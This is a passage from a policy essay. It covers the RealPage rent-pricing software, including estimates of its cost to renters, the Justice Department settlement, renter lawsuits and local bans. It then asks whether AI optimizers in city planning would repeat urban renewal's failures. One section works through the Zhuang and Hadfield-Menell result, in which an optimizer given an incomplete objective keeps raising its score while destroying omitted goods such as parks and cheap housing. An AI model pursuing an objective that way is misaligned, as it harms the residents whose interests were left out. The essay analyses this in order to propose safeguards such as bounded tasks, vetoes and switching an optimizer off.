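The Council of Economic Advisers estimated a much higher cost, $70 a month and $3.8 billion in 2023. The two estimates are not independent, because the council took its demand figures from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. It also based its calculation on the assumption that landlords using the software coordinate. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

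The council assumed that as more apartments use the software, a landlord's sensitivity to a rent increase moves in a straight line from the figure for one building to the figure for the whole market:

*e* = 4.79 − 2.86*s*

where *s* is the share of apartments using the software and *e* is the percentage of demand lost for each 1 percent increase in rent. In the standard formula, the most profitable rent is *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1). With a quarter of apartments using the software, rents would be 4.9 percent higher than with none, or about $73 on a rent of $1,500. With all of them using it, rents would be 64 percent higher, which is implausible. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026), summarizing earlier research, gives about 4 percent for a market where every landlord uses it, and only in certain periods. The smaller estimates are therefore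 more believable.

RealPage bought LRO from its main competitor in December 2017, which gave it more than 95 percent of adopters. If a larger pool of customers made coordination easier, rents should have risen most where the two programs overlapped. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant change, but this is a weak test because the two systems remained separate at first. A project at the UC Berkeley School of Information found that RealPage use predicted higher rents, but concluded that it was unclear whether coordination was responsible.

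According to PYMNTS, the economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol give a reason to expect the software to have a small effect. Apartment buildings are usually almost full, so a building that raises its rent loses fewer tenants than it would if its competitors had many vacancies. Each landlord therefore already has considerable power over its rents, and landlords gain less from acting together. This limits the harm from the software, but tenants face landlords with that power even without it.

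Even a real increase might come partly from better information instead of collusion. Competitors who learn that demand is strong may each raise rents for their own benefit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish the two.

### The lawsuits and the bans

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. The department and RealPage agreed on a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). The table compares the governments' allegations with the settlement's main terms.

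| | Allegation | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Data for recommending a rent | The software used competitors' confidential data | Only the landlord's own data or public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training models | The models learned from competitors' confidential data | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Limits on recommendations | A fixed floor but a flexible ceiling | Equal flexibility in both directions, which each landlord sets |
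| Accepting a price | RealPage pushed landlords toward automatic acceptance | Each landlord sets its own terms and can reject any price |

A monitor will check compliance with the settlement for three years. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Real Estate News (2025), and the company said landlords could use its software in line with the government's views. The Justice Department argued that settling avoided the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

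Landlords can still use the same models, and RealPage can still train those models on the landlords' pooled older data. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement would prevent the company from setting common pricing rules. The settlement partly addresses this concern by banning some features and letting the government inspect the code, but it doesn't ban competitors from using the same pricing program.

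In October 2026 Illinois announced that a court had refused to dismiss the case it and eight other states are pursuing against RealPage. The District of Columbia is suing separately, but a judge canceled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

Renters had also sued the company and about 50 apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, and the defendants deny wrongdoing (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). If the $25 estimate held throughout those seven years, renters paid nearly $9 billion extra, about 25 times the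 settlement total.

San Francisco passed a ban on this kind of software in 2024, and New York became the first state to do so in 2025. New laws may be necessary because antitrust cases often depend on proving that competitors made an agreement, whereas each landlord can sign a separate contract with the software company. McQuade (2025) argues that current antitrust law doesn't adequately cover RealPage's methods, and that new laws should target their essential features without burdening harmless ones.

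When Portland, Oregon, considered banning rent-setting software, the International Center for Law & Economics (2025) urged the city instead to prosecute explicit collusion, encourage landlords to disclose how they set rents, and increase the housing supply. A ban on all pricing software would lose the quicker rent cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim found in the recession. But disclosure would do little for a tenant if most nearby buildings used the same program, and prosecuting only explicit collusion would miss coordination between landlords who never talk to each other.

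### A bad measure and the wrong goal

Allegheny could correct its tool because it had chosen the goal and held much of the data needed for a better measure. RealPage's customers had no similar reason to change their program. Its measure was already accurate, and a better forecast of how much rent tenants would tolerate could have raised rents further. It took a lawsuit to impose the remedy, which was to take data away from the optimizer.

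Improving the priority score and banning shared data in rent-setting programs would not add any homes. A better score changes who waits, and rents may stay high after a ban wherever apartments are scarce. A city that allowed more building through its zoning could shorten the queue and give tenants more places to go when a landlord raised the rent, but the new homes would take years to build.

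## Would AI systems repeat the planners' failures? The argument step by step

The argument that AI systems would repeat the planners' failures has four premises:

1. Planning failed because its objectives left out what planners could not measure.
2. An AI system must also work from a reduced description of the city.
3. Stronger optimization makes an omission more costly.
4. Cities would find the resulting errors hard to reverse.

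If all four premises are true, a powerful optimizer in charge of streets, land and housing would probably do serious harm even if its designers meant well. But there is a good objection to each, and the first is partly wrong as stated.

### Did planning fail through ignorance or power?

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998) argues that a planned order always ignores essential features of the real one. He gives the example of a work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every written rule exactly and production almost stops, because the factory had depended on unwritten improvisations. In Scott's view, a planned city also depends on unplanned activity, and it fails to the extent that the plan ignores or suppresses that activity.

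The rival explanation is that officials often knew what they were destroying, or could easily have found out. Green's *The Smart Enough City* quotes the writer James Baldwin's remark that urban renewal "means negro removal". Green describes how Robert Moses, who ran New York's renewal program, ignored public input and used projects supposedly for the public good as cover for moving poor and Black residents. Green also attributes part of the decline of the city's public housing to underfunding and political neglect. Better measures of neighborhood life would not have stopped an official who wanted to clear the neighborhood.

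If ignorance was the main cause, officials should have changed course once they had the missing facts. In urban renewal they were slow to do so. Congress had foreseen the harm to tenants, since it required replacement homes. Funding continued for more than a decade after the Civil Rights Commission's question about race and Marc Fried's survey of grief. Researchers could also measure at least some of what the blight indices left out, as Fried did in his survey. Ignorance explains more of the failure at New York's Fire Department, where the analysts did not know how much harm a minute's delay would do. RealPage's customers fit neither explanation well, because they measured rent accurately and had no reason to count what tenants lost.

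The first premise is therefore easier to defend as the narrower claim that the objectives left out important things, whether or not anyone could have measured them. Power and money help explain whose losses the objectives left out, and better sensors would not correct an omission that benefits the people who set the objective.

Scott thought that a disaster required more than omissions. He listed four conditions, all necessary, in his view, for the worst cases, such as Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. The table applies them to urban renewal and to the AI systems that cities use now.

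| Scott's condition | American urban renewal | City AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative simplification | Blight scores and maps | Travel times, priority scores and similar measures |
| High-modernist belief | Strong among many planners | Strong among some promoters, weaker in cities that test the software first |
| A coercive state | Eminent domain, under elected governments | The city keeps its legal powers, but most systems cannot use them |
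| A society unable to resist | Displaced tenants had little influence | Boston's parents won within weeks, but people may not notice a slower crossing |

The first two conditions are not especially dangerous by themselves. Governments also need simplification to provide welfare, and Scott wrote that high-modernist plans "could spur reform" where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens. By his account, the United States should have been fairly safe. It avoided anything like collectivization, but families in Boston's West End still lost their neighborhood. Even in a democracy, a single district can come close to meeting the last two conditions if the city can take its land and its residents have too few votes to stop it. A city should therefore ask whether the particular people an AI system affects can resist it.

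Scott also applied his criticism to markets, which simplify by reducing quality to price. The difference, he wrote, is that for capitalists "simplification must pay". Rent-setting software can be very profitable, so it can spread without a planner or a coercive state.

### Can AI hold local knowledge?

Hayek thought a central office could not gather knowledge of particular times and places. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens this objection in two ways. It can make explicit the local knowledge that was previously tacit, meaning people used it but could not write it down. It can also process much more information in one place. Both changes affect who should make a decision, because the person on the spot may no longer be the only one who knows enough.

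Driving is an example of tacit knowledge that machines have acquired. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that studying the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill, yet cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* points out that a driver has a narrow range of actions in a physically constrained setting, and that a market is harder because it depends on people's intentions and on social meanings. A neighborhood depends on these too. But AI has been improving quickly, so an argument based on what AI currently does poorly may not hold for long.

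One of Scott's own examples supports the optimists. A physician at the turn of the twentieth century was unusually good at diagnosing early syphilis but could not explain how he did it. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for weeks, until they all realized that he was noticing a slight tremor in the patients' eyes. Other doctors could then look for it. A program that learns from examples might find such a sign without anyone having to describe it. But the hospital had laboratory tests that confirmed the diagnoses. A city has no similar test of whether a street is a good place to grow old, so a program would have less to learn from.

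Language models can at least read what residents say. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, describes large models as a way to use information that other people have accumulated. A model can read every complaint, letter and hearing transcript in a large city, which a planner in 1955 could not have done, and it can ask residents follow-up questions. These abilities give it an advantage over both a blight index and a busy official.

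Existing records cannot supply knowledge that people gain only by acting. Scott describes how forest engineers in Japan controlled erosion. An engineer built a small dam or two, waited to see how the valley responded, and then decided where to build next. The engineer could not have worked out the third step from records, because the valley had not yet responded to the second. A new bus route or public square is similar, since residents find uses for it that they could not have described beforehand. An AI system could also proceed by small steps, but it would have to wait for the results too.

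Better reading also doesn't help people who are missing from the data. Suppose that 6,000 homeowners and 4,000 tenants live in a district, and that 60 percent of the owners but only 20 percent of the tenants want a wider road. Overall support is 44 percent. If one owner in ten writes to the city but only one tenant in a hundred does, 368 of the 640 letters, or 57.5 percent, will favor the road. A model that understood every letter perfectly would still report a majority for a road that most residents don't want. The city could give the tenants' letters more weight, but it would then be relying on 40 letters to represent 4,000 people.

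The second premise is therefore true, but it is also true of every human official. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in a passage quoted in DeLong's *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, describe markets, bureaucracies and elections as systems that turn collective knowledge into "useful simplifications". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* treats AI as another such technology, one that reorganizes relationships among people. Local knowledge also has faults. Scott acknowledged that it is often tied to domination and exclusion.

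An AI system could become more dangerous than an official if people wrongly believed it left nothing out. In *The slovenly wilderness*, Horning argues that AI companies want customers to believe their systems can replace the knowledge people gain from their own situation, and so take power from the people who have that knowledge. A council that believed this might stop holding hearings, which would remove its best chance of learning what the system had missed.

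### When does an incomplete objective do harm?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of the third premise for a simplified world. A person cares about *L* goods but gives a machine an objective that includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. More of any good is better, but the goods compete for limited resources. The machine changes the world step by step until its score approaches its maximum.

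For example, suppose that four uses of land (roads, offices, parks and cheap housing) share 8 units, and that the residents' utility is

*U* = ln *s*<sub>1</sub> + ln *s*<sub>2</sub> + ln *s*<sub>3</sub> + ln *s*<sub>4</sub>

where each *s* is the land in one use. Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, and losing nearly all of a good is very costly. The city tells its optimizer to maximize only the first two terms, for roads and offices. The table follows the result from a starting point where the city has too little of both.

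| Roads and offices, each | Parks and cheap housing, each | Optimizer's score | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 3.99 | 0.01 | 2.77 | −6.44 |

Equal shares give the highest possible utility, 2.77. The optimizer reaches that point and then continues until utility falls to −6.44, while its own score rises at every step. A city that ran a short pilot would see a real improvement and have no warning that utility would later fall.

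The theorem gives two conditions under which any incomplete objective will eventually do this kind of harm. The first is that moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact, or closed and bounded.) This is true, for example, if each extra unit of a good matters less than the last but still uses at least a fixed amount of resources. The second is that at least one omitted good can fall far enough to guarantee that utility ends up below any given level, however low.

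In many real situations at least one of these conditions fails. If a law guaranteed at least 1 unit each of parks and cheap housing, the optimizer would have to stop at the third row, where residents are no worse off than when it started. If the goods were perfect substitutes, so that residents cared only about the total, utility would be 8 in every row. The theorem also describes an optimizer that keeps optimizing a fixed objective. Most city software can take only a few kinds of action; a traffic signal controller, for example, cannot turn a park into a road.

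An optimizer can also begin by removing waste, which need not make anyone worse off. Repairing a broken vehicle detector, for example, may save time for both drivers and pedestrians. The trade-offs become unavoidable only after such gains run out.

The third premise is thus true in the long run under these conditions, but not for every increase in optimizing power. The traffic simulations support this weaker version, since larger networks did worse with some flawed objectives but not with others.

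### Would a city notice the error in time?

Engineers can restore an old signal plan in minutes, which is the main objection to the fourth premise. But the total harm from an error also depends on how long it takes someone to notice:

*H* = *h*(*D* + *R*) + *P*

where *h* is the harm per day, *D* is the number of days before anyone notices, *R* is the number of days needed to reverse the change, and *P* is any harm that remains afterward. Suppose that new signal timings waste 20 hours of pedestrians' time a day. If the city notices after 30 days and restores the old timings in one, the loss is 620 hours. If nobody measures pedestrian delay for five years, it is more than 36,000 hours, although reversing the change still takes only a day.

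*R* can also grow as a city comes to depend on the software. A school district that has planned its bus routes with a program for ten years may no longer employ anyone who can do it by hand. New York's Fire Department had a similar problem in 2003, when nobody understood the old siting model well enough to restore a lost feature. Scott describes the same kind of dependence among farmers who adopted hybrid seed. This seed does not breed true, so they have to buy it each year instead of saving their own. He also argues that only people with long experience can interpret the results of a first step and choose the next one. A city that lets its experienced staff go may therefore take longer both to notice errors and to fix them.

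*P* is largest when people build around the system. Green compares digital technology with the car because Dan Doctoroff, the head of the urban technology company Sidewalk Labs, had promised a revolution in city life on the same scale. Cities rebuilt their streets for smooth traffic, and Green says they have spent much of the past half century trying to undo the damage. An AI system that recommends where to put roads and homes could have equally lasting effects, even if the city can quickly delete the software.

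Planners have long hoped to find errors in advance with computer models of whole cities. In 1973 the American planner Douglass Lee attacked the first generation of these models in *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*. He listed "seven sins", including that the models tried to cover too much at once, worked at too coarse a scale, needed too much data and cost too much. Miller (2018), in *The case for microsimulation frameworks for integrated urban models*, replies that newer methods can avoid at least five of the seven. Microsimulation represents each person, household and firm separately, so it can estimate which households lose when a rail line raises rents, which an averaged model would hide. Miller also thinks the expense is small compared with the billions cities spend on transportation.

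Miller concedes that Lee's most important criticism, the lack of sound theory, is still a serious concern. Computing power does not solve it, because a model can simulate millions of households in detail using a wrong theory of why they move. Each run also simulates only one possible future. If rents would rise sharply in 20 percent of runs, a single run has an 80 percent chance of missing this. Ten runs would reduce that chance to about 11 percent, but Miller says modelers rarely repeat their runs because repetition takes so much computing time and the results are hard to interpret.

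Even with a perfect forecast, people would disagree about what counts as an error. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that policies on social problems cannot be correct or false in the way that a solution to an equation can. Because people disagree about the public good and what is equitable, they argued, it makes no sense to call a policy optimal without severe qualifications. They called these problems "wicked" and argued that no test of a solution is final, because its consequences continue for years and later ones may outweigh earlier ones. The Prussian forests, for example, would have passed any test for almost a century before the harm appeared.

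Tests can be useful even when none of them is final. A city can learn within weeks whether people wait longer at a crossing, even if it can never settle how much that wait should count. The fourth premise is therefore weak for signal timing but strong for demolition, new roads and land-use plans, where the harm lasts and people disagree most about goals.

### Five safeguards

Researchers and critics have proposed several ways to reduce these risks. The evidence for them comes mainly from theory, simulations and single cases.

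**Bounded tasks.** The simplest protection is to let an optimizer change only a few things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine keeps every good its objective omits at its starting level, and the objective reflects how people value the goods it includes, a higher score always means higher utility. They acknowledge that this is hard because the omitted goods are numerous and often unknown. A city can get part of the benefit by denying the optimizer the means to affect those goods, but it should measure the results over a wider area than the system controls.

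A trial can reveal an omission before a city uses an optimizer more widely, as long as the trial area is compared with one far enough away. Suppose that journeys on the trial streets fall from 20 minutes to 18, but diverted cars raise journeys on neighboring streets from 20 to 21. If the city compares the two, the optimizer will appear to have saved 3 minutes. Comparing both with a distant area where journeys stayed at 20 minutes would show that journeys became 2 minutes shorter on the trial streets and 1 minute longer on the neighboring ones. Trials are much less useful for effects that take years to appear, such as induced demand. A city would also have to repeat the trial whenever it installed a more capable optimizer.

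**Revisable objectives.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining from an incomplete objective by changing it as conditions change. At each stage the objective should contain the goods with the highest sensitivity. A good's sensitivity is the utility from a little more of it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the land example the sensitivity is 1/*s*. It starts at 1 for roads and offices and ⅓ for parks and cheap housing, so the city is right to favor roads and offices at first. It should stop favoring them once all four are equal. If it continues to the third row, the sensitivities are reversed, and it should switch to parks and cheap housing.

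The proof holds only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. If it might destroy a good left out of its objective for almost no gain, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Someone must also notice that parks and cheap housing have become scarce, even though neither is in the objective. California took seven years to replace level of service after the law passed. That is fast enough for a rule that affects a few new projects at a time, but far too slow for software that changes thousands of signals every day.

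**Vetoes for the people affected.** Of the five, only a veto directly addresses the rival explanation of planning's failures, because it gives power to people whose losses an official might prefer to ignore. Scott valued democracy as a check on bureaucracy and another source of information, although *High Modernism made our world* judges his proposals much less compelling than his criticism. The 1949 housing law required a hearing, but tenants whose objections failed there still had to leave.

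Vetoes can also block good changes. If ten groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of objecting to any plan, only about 35 percent of plans will survive, however good they are. Organized groups also use vetoes more easily than others, so homeowners could stop apartments that future tenants need. Limiting vetoes to the most serious personal losses, such as a home or a livelihood, would avoid much of this. Changes in the view or in traffic could be left to an ordinary vote.

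**Limits on optimization.** A city can also stop an optimizer before it reaches extremes. The penalty for departing from ordinary driving did this in the merging simulation, but staying close to current practice also preserves its unfairness. Fixed minimums are easier to understand and enforce. Boston's minimum crossing time works like the guaranteed unit of parks in the land example, because no gain for drivers can justify going below it. But minimums protect only what someone has thought to list, so they work best when residents can add to the list.

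The right combination depends mostly on *P*, the harm that remains after a city reverses its decision. For signal timings, *P* is usually small, so an optimizer can act by itself within fixed minimums while the city measures the results and revises the objective. For demolition, most of the harm is permanent. A trial or a revised objective would not help families who had already moved, so the city needs families' consent and an official's judgment before it demolishes their homes.
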